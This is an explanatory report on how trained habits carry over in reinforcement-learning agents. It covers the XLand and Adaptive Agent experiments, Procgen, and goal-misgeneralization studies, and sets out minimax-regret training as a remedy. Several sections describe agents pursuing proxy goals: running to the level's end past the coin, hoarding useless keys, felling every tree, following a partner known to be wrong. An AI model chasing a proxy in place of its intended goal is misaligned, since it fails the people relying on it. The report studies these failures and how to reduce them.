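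### Avoiding conflict with other players

The evidence on how the agent behaved towards other players is more systematic. The team had each of the thirteen saved copies of the fifth-generation agent play against every copy, including itself, for a total of 13 × 13 = 169 pairings. In hide and seek and a version of Chicken, each pairing played one episode in each of 1,000 worlds. In a game about avoiding conflict, each pairing played 1,000 episodes in a single world.

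The conflict game has a purple sphere and a yellow sphere. One player earns reward if either sphere is on an orange floor, and the other only if the yellow sphere is on a grey floor. Both players start equally far from both spheres and can see all the target floors, so the first player can use the purple sphere and leave the yellow one to its opponent without travelling farther.

Copies of the agent saved later in training increasingly chose the uncontested purple sphere when they played against themselves, but their scores in this game stayed about the same. Early copies did not avoid conflict with later ones, and their scores fell as their opponents became more experienced.

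This behaviour grew without a clear gain in reward, which makes it one of the more interesting results about habits. The copies had never trained against each other or on this game, so reward from the game cannot have taught them to give way. Avoiding a contested object may have earned reward in training tasks, where opponents were getting stronger, and then carried over to this game, where it made little difference. A stored disposition would be expected to carry over in this way. The result is not evidence that the agent valued peace for its own sake, because the habit didn't reduce its reward, so the game couldn't show what the agent would give up to keep it.

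The agent may also have simply come to prefer purple spheres, or the side of the room where the purple one lay. To avoid the conflict on purpose, it would have to watch which sphere the other player was heading for. Swapping the colours and positions, or replacing the opponent with one that stood still, would test whether it was doing so, but Stooke and colleagues describe only one version of the game.

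In Chicken, each player can either cooperate or try to dominate. If both try to dominate, neither can earn reward that way. Copies of the agent playing against each other cooperated more as training went on, but they were more likely to dominate against very early copies. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation needs a capable partner. They represented the larger payoff for domination by giving the player two options that satisfy its goal instead of one. But XLand gives at most 1 point per step however many options hold, so a player who dominates does not earn double, and cooperating involves less of a sacrifice than in the textbook version of Chicken.

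Improvement was clearest in hide and seek. Later copies of the agent were better at both hiding and seeking, although the team had kept the game out of training. The seeking half was already familiar, however, because the agents had played games in which their goal was to see the other player, who had a different goal.

### A new goal halfway through

During training, an agent's goal never changed within an episode. Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of a mid-episode change on 500 tasks, each with a single-condition goal and a motionless co-player. They lengthened each episode by half, to 1,350 steps. The agent pursued one goal for the first 450 steps, which did not count toward its score, then received a different goal for the remaining 900.

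For comparison, the team ran the same test but wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, and the scores were almost the same. An agent that kept pursuing its old goal, or was slow to drop it, would have done worse with its memory intact. Stooke and colleagues attribute this flexibility partly to the network's design, in which the running memory never receives the goal and so doesn't need correcting when the goal changes.

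The near-equal scores show no clear benefit from memory, even though the agent that kept its memory had already spent 450 steps, a full minute, in the world and might have been expected to find things faster. Perhaps the goals were so simple that there was little to gain, or perhaps the agent did not make much use of what it had seen. The test also involved no habit that the new goal made useless, so it shows that the agent could drop a goal but not whether it could drop a routine.

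### Where it failed

According to the list in the appendices, the agent earned reward at least once on 36 of the 42 handwritten tasks and never on the other six.

| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it can see but cannot go to directly |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a co-player that follows it onto a certain floor |
| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a smaller, higher floor |
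| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near certain objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object across a wide gap in the floor |

The gap tasks are the closest example of a useful habit becoming harmful. The agent has to build a bridge across a chasm it can't climb out of, but it falls in and stays there. Training worlds had no inescapable pits, so a fall had never done more than delay the agent. Stooke and colleagues say that the agents seem to assume they can't get trapped. A simpler explanation may be that the agent had never had a reason to check, since heading for its target without checking would have worked well in every training world.

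The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb more than one floor. This would make sense if its one successful ramp came from throwing things until something landed well. When each ramp depends on luck, the chances multiply, so a hypothetical 30% chance of building each ramp would give a 9% chance of building two. An agent that understood how ramps work would have less trouble with the second than with the first.

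In Make Follow Easy, the co-player follows the agent wherever it goes, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor and wait. But the agent cannot see the co-player's goal and would have to discover by trial that it is being followed. It would move cubes and look at the result, but it did not test how another player responded to its own movements. Training had given it little reason to learn to do this, since tasks that required it to place an opponent on a floor were usually impossible, and the task filter would have rejected them.

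### What a little more training added

The team fine-tuned the agent on individual handwritten tasks for 100 million steps each, about half an hour of computing. They compared the fine-tuned agent with the agent before fine-tuning and with a new agent trained from scratch on the same task for the same number of steps. The percentages are shares of the 900-point limit, averaged over the tasks chosen for this experiment.

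| Agent | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| New agent, 100 million steps from scratch | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

The zero-shot figure is well below the 65% for all 42 tasks, so the tasks chosen for fine-tuning were harder than average for the agent. On most of them, the new agent earned nothing. Fine-tuning took 100 million steps, only one two-thousandth of the training a fifth-generation agent had already received. Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340%, although 77% is only about twice 39%. Both figures can be correct if some tasks started from very low scores, because a small gain in points is then a very large percentage gain.

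The comparison shows that earlier training gave the agent a much better starting point, but not which part of that training helped. An agent that can already see, steer and pick things up has a great advantage, even without a habit of experimenting. After fine-tuning, the agent could reliably lead its co-player to the target floor in Make Follow Easy. It may have learned this from half an hour of rewarded training on that one task, without acquiring a general habit of testing how other players behave.

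## How does the Adaptive Agent experiment within a task?

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) experiments by trying combinations of objects, remembering the results and using them in later attempts at the same task. DeepMind developed it after the 2021 XLand agent. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) tested AdA on tasks that often hide the world's rules, and measured whether its score rose as it gained experience. Their evidence covers many more tasks than the few episodes in which the 2021 agent rearranged cubes or threw slabs.

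### Rules the player has to discover

AdA's training environment, XLand 2.0, adds production rules to the original XLand. Each rule has a condition and a possibly empty list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it vanish and the listed objects appear. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube whenever the two come within a metre of each other. The goals are simpler than in the original XLand. Each is a single condition, such as holding a black cube, but the object it requires may not exist until the player makes it. Bauer and colleagues estimate that goals and rules together give at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

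To build a single-player task, the program picks a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten objects that the chain doesn't use. It also adds dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce nothing helpful. Some use up objects needed for the goal, so triggering one can make the task unsolvable until the world resets. Bauer and colleagues included dead ends to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could. Dead ends also make it riskier to move objects around until something useful happens, which may be how the 2021 agent made its ramp.

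The program can also hide parts of the rules. It may hide a whole rule, so that the player knows only that the rule exists. It may hide one object wherever that object occurs in the rules. Or it may hide the relation in a condition, so that the player knows which two objects matter but not, for instance, whether they have to touch or only come near each other.

### Several trials, one memory

AdA learned by meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks, attempting each one repeatedly, so that it learns how to learn within a task. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps, depending on the task. The world then returns to its starting state, except that the agent may face a different direction. In training, an episode had one to six trials of the same task. AdA kept its memory between trials but started each episode with an empty memory.

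AdA also receives its reward from the previous step as an input, together with its last action, the time left and the number of trials remaining. So unlike the 2021 agent, AdA can detect directly when its actions have led to reward.

Three Spheres Jumbled, one of the hand-written test tasks, shows why remembering earlier trials helps. Only one of three spheres creates the object the player needs when picked up, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. On the first trial, the player can only guess which sphere to pick up. The table gives the chance of success for two imaginary players.

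| Player | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh every time | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Repeats a success and never repeats a failure | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Over three trials, the player with a memory succeeds twice on average and the player without one succeeds once. Training on many tasks like this would reward an agent for remembering the result of a failed attempt and acting on it.

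In Three Spheres Jumbled, a player loses no reward by exploring in its first trial, because it has no clues and so nothing better to do. In other tasks, exploring means giving up reward. Suppose a player knows a method that earns 4 points per trial. It could instead use one trial, earning nothing, to test a new method that has a 50% chance of earning 12 points per trial. After the test, it can expect to average 8 points per trial, since it can return to the old method if the new one fails. The test loses 4 points if there is only one trial and breaks even if there are two. Over six trials, it raises the expected total from 24 points to 40.

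AdA's training weakened this incentive by discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, including across trials. A reward one trial later therefore counts for about 47% of an immediate one if trials last 75 steps, and only 5% if they last 300. With either weighting, the later reward gained from the test in this example would never make up for the reward lost by running it, however many trials followed. Training would still have favoured using anything already in memory, and exploring when that increased reward within the same trial or soon afterwards.

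The results fit this reasoning. Bauer and colleagues found that AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical in episodes of one trial and of eight. If AdA had given up early reward to gather information for later, it would have scored lower on the first trial of the longer episodes. The researchers suggest that giving up early reward may not be worthwhile in XLand 2.0, or that the training may have discouraged it, partly by discounting later rewards.

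### Wrong Pair Disappears

A held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears shows how AdA uses its memory. AdA has to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube in the world at the start. Two production rules apply, and AdA knows only that they exist. Bauer and colleagues write out their structure in an appendix:

- Object 1 touching object 2 → a black cube
- Object 3 touching object 2 → nothing

Object 2 appears in both rules. If AdA brings it into contact with object 3, both vanish, and AdA loses an object it needs to make the cube. Searching is also difficult because the landscape blocks much of the view and has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

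In the example episode, each trial lasts 20 seconds. In the first, AdA tries combining objects, reaches the dead end and scores 0. The reset restores the lost objects, but AdA's memory still holds what happened to them. In the second trial, it combines the right pair, picks up the black cube and scores 13. In the third, it gathers the same objects by a more efficient route and scores 16, because making the cube sooner leaves more time to earn reward for holding it.

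A player can achieve this success without elaborate reasoning, by not repeating its mistake. If only the three objects in the rules are in play, they form three pairs. One pair makes the cube, one disappears and one does nothing. Once the player has seen a pair disappear, two pairs remain, and the wrong one is harmless. The player will therefore make the cube on the second trial if it has time to try both.

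One episode could have gone well by chance, since AdA's behaviour is partly random. On the paper's website, Bauer and colleagues describe their recordings as "common behavioural patterns" and caution that the recordings do not represent every episode. Average scores are stronger evidence. AdA's average score on the last trial of Wrong Pair Disappears rose with the number of trials, and with eight trials it came close to the score of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the hand-written tasks.

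### Scores on unseen tasks

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks. Bauer and colleagues excluded any combination of goal and rules that was in the training set, and they used landscapes kept out of training. Like the generated tasks of 2021, these tasks were held out but not out-of-distribution. AdA's score is its reward on the last trial divided by the best last-trial reward of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks, so a score of 1 means AdA did as well as that agent.

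| Measure on the generated test tasks | One trial | Last of 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The gain was especially large at the 20th percentile, where reward rose from almost nothing on the first attempt to more than half of the fine-tuned agent's. Training on repeated trials did not make first attempts worse. An agent trained only on single-trial episodes did no better than AdA when both had one trial.

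AdA kept improving for about 13 trials, more than twice the maximum in training, and then stopped. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with extended memory, kept adapting in episodes of more than half an hour.

An agent's score can rise across trials for reasons other than experimentation. An agent that remembers where the objects are will reach them faster on its second trial, even if it discovers no hidden rule. The aggregate figures combine this kind of learning with the discovery of rules. Separating the two would require comparing improvement on tasks with visible rules to improvement on tasks with hidden rules, in the same landscapes.

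A separate version of AdA, trained partly on two-player tasks with a shared goal, improved with experience on almost 90% of held-out cooperative tasks. On tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of AdA did much better together than AdA did with a partner acting at random. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies divided the work. Part of the difference may come from the random partner getting in the way or triggering a dead-end rule. In the recorded episodes, though, copies of AdA did learn to pass objects over a wall to each other, and they coordinated better after more trials.

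### The comparison with human players

To test whether AdA learned as quickly as people, the team recruited 100 human players for its 30 hand-written single-player tasks. Each player first practised on 23 other tasks. They then played each test task for only one episode of one, two, three, five or eight trials, because they would have remembered the task in a second episode. This gave about 19 human results for each task and number of trials.

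Both AdA and the human players scored higher with more trials. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as steeply as the humans, especially over the first few trials. But the humans played over a network connection, and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues therefore also rescaled each group's results to that group's own range of scores, and AdA's curve then lay above the human one.

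Rescaling shows how quickly each group approached its own best level, but it removes any difference in how good that level was. If one group improved from 10 points to 20 and another from 40 to 80, dividing each group's scores by its maximum would make both curves rise from 0.5 to 1. Rescaling also can't remove the effect of lag on learning, for example if lag kept a player from noticing which contact had made an object vanish.

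AdA had another advantage. It never trained on these hand-written tasks, but the team used scores on them to help choose the training settings for its best agent. "Human timescale" describes only the time that AdA needs on a new task. Its 100 billion training steps come to more than a century of play, even if each step was a single frame of the simulation.

People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects close together, but either object is destroyed if the player lifts or touches it. The solution is to push them together with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that the task lies too far outside the training distribution. AdA failed even after watching a human solve the task, and so did the fine-tuned agent. AdA's failure after the demonstration also indicates that missing information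 wasn't its only problem.

AdA outperformed people on other tasks, including one that required combining eight objects on top of a high plateau without knocking them off. All the rules were visible, so the hard part was probably controlling the objects rather than working out what to do.

### What adaptation depended on

An agent gains little from experimenting if it can't recall the results. The team compared three kinds of memory in networks of equal size. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has observed into a running summary, failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets the network look back at stored records of particular moments, closed most of the gap between it and the best performer, a Transformer, which is built around attention. Longer memories also helped, even when a shorter one could already hold the whole episode.

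Recurrent agents have had trouble with similar tasks elsewhere. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) presents a set of grid worlds for research on meta-reinforcement learning. On one of its benchmarks, a recurrent agent still performed below the optimum after a trillion steps, though the agent's type of memory is only one possible reason.

Agents trained on a uniform sample of tasks did much worse than agents trained with an automatic curriculum. One curriculum adapted the 2021 task filter and compared the agent with a policy that did nothing. The other, prioritised level replay, kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent's predictions of future reward were least accurate, and returned to them often. It measured these errors only on the last trial. Large errors are expected while an agent explores, but if they persist after several trials, the agent probably still has something to learn from the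 task. Prioritised level replay did better than the filter, particularly when the agent had many trials.

The team also compared a pool of 200 million training tasks, built from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with a pool of 25 billion, built from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on unseen tasks, and the larger of two networks benefited more. Bauer and colleagues conclude that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool. Because the larger pool had both more worlds and more games, the experiment doesn't show which contributed more.

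More tasks may not help much if they are too alike. In another comparison, one set of agents trained in varied landscapes and another in a single empty room. The room had enough different starting positions to make the two pools of tasks similar in size. Larger networks kept performing better in the varied landscapes, but in the empty room, performance fell once networks grew beyond a moderate size. The two sets of agents had learned from different teachers, so the landscapes may not account for the whole difference.

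Larger networks generally scored higher after the same number of training steps, and their advantage grew with the number of trials. But the largest, with 265 million parameters in its Transformer, did much worse than one with 23 million when both were trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller network when it also learned to match a small, already trained teacher for its first 4 billion steps, a technique called distillation. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's training steps.

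The 2021 agent may have inherited its habit of handling objects from teachers trained on self reward-play, the reward for change. AdA's teacher trained from scratch in the same way as AdA, without any such reward. AdA's behavior therefore shows that ordinary reward can be enough to produce experimentation when the agent has repeated trials and a suitable memory. This doesn't settle where the 2021 agent's habit came from, because the two agents differed in many other ways.

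Like the 2021 ablations, these comparisons measured agents' scores but not how often they experimented. Most used only one training run per condition, which the team considered sufficient because five runs of a smaller AdA with different random starting weights had given very similar results.

### A procedure or a fixed pattern?

The looking-first agent in the earlier worked example used the same action in every room. AdA may instead reuse a procedure for finding things out across tasks, such as trying a combination, repeating it if it works and trying another if it doesn't. The actions AdA takes would then depend on the evidence in each task, even though the procedure stays the same.

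Bauer and colleagues built four hand-written tasks that help separate these possibilities. They call them the Same Signature tasks because all four look identical at the start. Each has the same landscape, the same objects and three hidden rules, but the solutions differ.

| Task | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Match Colours | Bring together two objects of the same colour |
| Three Steps | Trigger all three rules |
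| Two Dead Ends | Trigger the one useful rule and avoid the other two |
| Destroy to Protect | Destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, or both will vanish |

No fixed sequence of actions suits all four, so an agent has to act, observe the result and adjust. In Match Colours, Bauer and colleagues observed AdA trying different objects until it found the right rule.

The researchers also tested what AdA did when it no longer needed to explore. A fine-tuned agent controlled the player during the first trial and solved the task, while AdA received the observations in its own memory. AdA then took over. In Match Colours, it triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. On tasks with three or more rules to trigger, it tended to remember only some of them and keep exploring.

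The demonstration removes the benefit of exploring, much like telling the looking-first agent where its target is. AdA stopped exploring when the demonstration was simple enough for it to remember, as one would expect if it explored in order to find the solution. An agent that valued new combinations for their own sake would have had a reason to keep trying them, although the experiment did not measure how much reward AdA might have given up to do so.

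A learned procedure can still be a stored habit that particular conditions trigger. For example, training may have fixed a rule in AdA's weights such as "repeat what earned reward, and otherwise try something else". That rule would also make AdA explore before a demonstration and stop exploring after it.

AdA was also slow to correct at least one habit despite evidence against it. In two tasks with the same layout, a yellow cube lay to the right and a black cube to the left. When its goal was the yellow cube, AdA tended to take the left path for several trials, even though it earned nothing there. Bauer and colleagues could not tell whether training had given it a preference for black cubes or for going left. A single demonstration by a human player corrected the error, so AdA evidently made much better use of evidence that the right path worked than of its own repeated failures on the left.

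### How far the exploration is "hypothesis-driven"

Bauer and colleagues call AdA's exploration "hypothesis-driven". This is true in the modest sense that AdA tries different combinations and later acts on the results. A stronger reading is that AdA represents several possible rules, predicts what would happen under each, and chooses actions that help decide between them. The recordings and scores don't establish this. A player that only avoided failed combinations and repeated successful ones could make the same progress in Wrong Pair Disappears.

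A variant of that task could provide a stricter test. In the partly hidden version, the player knows that the useful rule and the dead-end rule share one object, but not which one. If a world has only four objects, A, B, C and D, and B and C have just vanished after touching, one of them must be the shared object. The pair that makes the cube then contains either B or C, so the player can rule out A with D without trying it. After the reset, a player that only avoids repeating its mistake has five pairs left and would try A with D first about 20% of the time. A player that tests hypotheses would start with one of the other four. Counting how often AdA tries A with D first over many such tasks would show whether it draws conclusions about combinations it has never tried.

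## How does the range of training tasks shape the habits that transfer?

Training on more tasks makes a habit more likely to carry over to new ones, but an agent learns when to stop only if some of those tasks penalise it for continuing. Agents trained on 100,000 levels of a maze game later gathered keys they couldn't use, because keys had been scarce in training. The XLand agent's failures at chasms fit the same pattern, since none of its millions of training tasks included an inescapable pit.

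### How many levels are enough?

The Adaptive Agent scored higher on unseen tasks when it trained on a larger pool of tasks. Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with levels generated by a program, offers an independent check on this result. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained separate agents for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, then played levels outside its training set.

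In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap closed. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, agents trained on larger sets also scored higher on the training levels, even though they had more levels to learn. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum in the range of levels, which helps once an agent can apply what it learns on one level to another.

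In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues found that a training score can overstate what agents have learned. The agents met the same levels in the same order in every episode, moving to the next level when they completed one and starting again when they failed. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

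The usual tests on Procgen use 200 or 500 levels, depending on the difficulty setting, which is far fewer than 10,000. At that scale, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents trained with leading algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) do significantly worse on new levels than on training levels in all 16 games. Larger networks reduced this gap in Cobbe and colleagues' tests with 500 levels, whereas larger versions of the Adaptive Agent were especially prone to overfitting. The two teams used very different networks and tasks, so neither result supports a general rule about network size.

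Procgen supports the claim that range matters, but it provides little evidence about habits such as experimenting. Each agent trains and is tested on a single game, so the results measure transfer to new levels of that game, not to other games. The designers also made the games playable with little memory and without special rewards for exploring, so a good player mainly has to recognise what is on the screen and react to it.

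### The coin at the end of every level

An agent can train on many levels without seeing the variation it needs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with modified Procgen games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The training set had 100,000 levels, ten times the largest number Cobbe and colleagues had found necessary, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

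When the researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had always led to the coin in training, and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin itself. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and doing so more often reduced it further.

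A little variation in the training tasks doesn't always prevent agents from learning an unwanted habit. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The team then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with a coin anywhere in the level.

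### Keys that open nothing

The coin and the corner are features that happened to coincide with reward. In Keys and Chests, another maze game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent earns reward only by opening chests. It picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Gathering keys is closer to the habits in XLand because it is a real means to the goal.

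The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Almost any key the agent could reach would open a chest, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues say that it does this "routinely" but don't give a frequency.

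An invented example shows how the surplus keys can cost the agent reward. Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and each key takes 5 steps to fetch. The agent needs only 3 keys. If it gathers the other 7 before opening any chest, it opens every chest 7 × 5 = 35 steps later than it could have. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the chests are then worth

0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70

or about 70% of what they would have been worth without the detour. The habit is the same one that earned reward in training, and each key still takes only 5 steps, but the 7 extra keys now buy nothing.

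The penalty is much smaller at the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, where the same delay would leave the chests worth about 97% of their original value. Even if one training maze in ten were like this, and all mazes were worth about the same, the habit would lower the average score by only about 0.3%. Training might take a long time to correct such a small loss, just as it might never teach the agent in the earlier rooms to look first only when necessary. A time limit can make the loss larger. If an episode ended at step 128 and the agent would otherwise have opened its last chest at step 100, a 35-step detour would make it miss that chest.

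Gathering more than one key before opening a chest may save a second trip if the keys lie close together. To identify overshooting, an observer therefore has to compare the keys an agent collects with the number it could still use, or its route with the best one available.

### Shields after the danger has passed

An overshooting habit can also appear when the only change is how long the agent spends in the world. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. A good player therefore collects shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

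The team trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, others on 100 and others on 200, and tested them all on 200. Monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so the agents with the shortest training had little experience without them. In the longer test, agents often destroyed every monster, and those trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

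The comparison is fairly robust for such a simple experiment. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes. All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time their performance had levelled off, so the 25-step agents were not just undertrained. The important difference was that 100-step episodes lasted long enough for collecting shields to stop being useful.

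The agents trained on 25-step episodes had some information about what to do, since they earned points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. But a policy that put shields first scored well in nearly every situation they met, so they had little reason to learn when to change.

An agent can cause this kind of shift through its own progress. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down and learns in a world that is never reset. At first it chops so poorly that improving always increases its reward. Later it becomes good enough to clear the whole grid. New trees appear more slowly when fewer are standing. Under the team's formula, the chance of a new tree is about 9% with one tree left and one in a million with none. The agent's reward fell to almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave the last few trees standing.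 In a version where an empty grid could never regrow, the agent could not recover after clearing it.

### Following a partner who is wrong

The researchers designed the worlds with the shields and trees to produce the effect, but Shah and colleagues also describe an unintended case. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training it sometimes had a partner that visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route after the partner disappeared, so it didn't have to find the order by trial and error.

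For the test, the researchers supplied a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, even as it kept losing points, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Like the Adaptive Agent, it received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But every partner in training had visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent had never needed to decide whether a partner was worth following. Training with a wider range of partners might teach it to be selective, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

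These cases show that useful habits can overshoot in several kinds of world, but not how often this happens. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display the problem, so the examples are poor evidence of how likely it is in an ordinary training run.

### Looking for tasks where a habit costs most

If a habit overshoots because training seldom penalises the excess, one remedy is to look for the tasks that penalise it and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to do this without knowing in advance which habit will go wrong. Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best score that any policy could get on a level and the score the agent gets. In symbols, the regret of a policy π on a level θ is

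G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected discounted reward. A low score doesn't always mean high regret. If an agent earns nothing on an impossible level, its regret is zero, because no other policy could have done better.

The looking-first rooms at the start of this report show how this differs from averaging. Looking takes 5 steps and saves 40 if the target is hidden. The table gives the regret of three policies in wasted steps.

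| Policy | Target hidden | Target in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Always look first | 0 | 5 |
| Never look first | 35 | 0 |
| Look first only if the target is out of view | 0 | 0 |

When 80% of the training rooms have hidden targets, always looking first wastes an average of only one step per room. A regret-based curriculum, which selects the rooms where the agent wastes the most steps, would train that agent only in rooms with the target in plain view, where it wastes five steps every time. If the agent then stopped looking altogether, the curriculum would switch to rooms with hidden targets, where the agent would waste 35 steps. Only the selective policy, which looks first only when the target is hidden, has no regret in either kind of room.

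Minimax regret training aims for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It resembles a contest in which one side chooses levels to increase the agent's regret and the agent tries to reduce it.

### What the theory guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with ordinary training when most levels don't separate the intended goal from a proxy, a goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. They call levels that do separate the two "distinguishing". Their first theorem covers training that aims to maximise the average score but, like real training, falls slightly short of the best possible one.

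Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training can end up 0.05 short of the best average, and 3% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other 97%. Even if it scores 0 on every distinguishing level, it loses at most 0.03 on average, so training may end with this agent. If 95% of the levels in use are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than 0.8 on each by following the proxy, it will lose more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average. The theorem shows that ordinary training allows such an agent, but not that training will produce one.

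The second theorem gives a guarantee for minimax regret. If an agent can see everything about a level, some policy plays every level as well as possible, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. An agent that gets within 0.05 of this minimum therefore has an average regret of at most 0.05 on any mix of levels the adversary could choose. The levels it later meets are one such mix, so it must score within 0.05 of the best possible on them. The proxy-following agent fails this standard because the adversary can give it nothing but distinguishing levels.

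This guarantee depends on strong conditions. The training program must be able to produce distinguishing levels, and the reward on those levels must be correct. The adversary must also find the levels with the highest regret, or nearly the highest. Minimax regret does not help an agent deal with inescapable pits if the agent never trains in a world that has one.

The result is weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters, as in XLand. In Three Spheres Jumbled, the Adaptive Agent's guessing game, a player has only a one-in-three chance of choosing the working sphere on its first trial. Its regret is large because a player that already knew the answer would succeed at once, and skill can't remove that regret. A curriculum that selects tasks with high regret could concentrate on games like this, and the agent would then have no incentive to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere. Abdel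 Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for partly hidden worlds, but it allows a shortfall that grows with the amount of regret that can't be removed.

### How the regret methods did in practice

The team tested the idea in three maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In each game, they varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that agents needed to learn the intended goal under random sampling.

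| Game | Typical training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Random sampling trains the agent on every level it draws from the generator. The simpler regret-based method, a form of prioritised level replay, estimates the agent's regret on many levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates, and trains the agent only on stored levels. The more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the altered versions with high regret.

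The store makes rare levels a larger share of training. Suppose one level in a thousand is distinguishing, and an agent has learned to go to the corner whether the cheese is there or not. With random sampling, only 0.1% of its training would expose the mistake. A method that examined a million levels would find about a thousand distinguishing ones. If the agent's regret was close to zero on all the others, those thousand would stay in the store and make up about a quarter of it. ACCEL could raise the share further by adding copies of them with different walls.

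In most of the experiments, the regret-based methods chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did, and their agents still learned the intended goal when the generator produced a smaller share of these levels. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with each of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three games even when only one generated level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

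Training for longer was a poor substitute for choosing levels by regret. In Cheese on a Dish, random sampling slowly overcame the error at a share of one in a thousand when the team trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained with random sampling for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step, because agents also had to play levels just to estimate regret.

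Part of the difficulty in that game came from the agent's input, which encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. This made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers encoded each position once, random sampling was somewhat robust even with few distinguishing levels. The thresholds in the table therefore depend on the agent's input as well as the mix of levels, and may not apply to another game.

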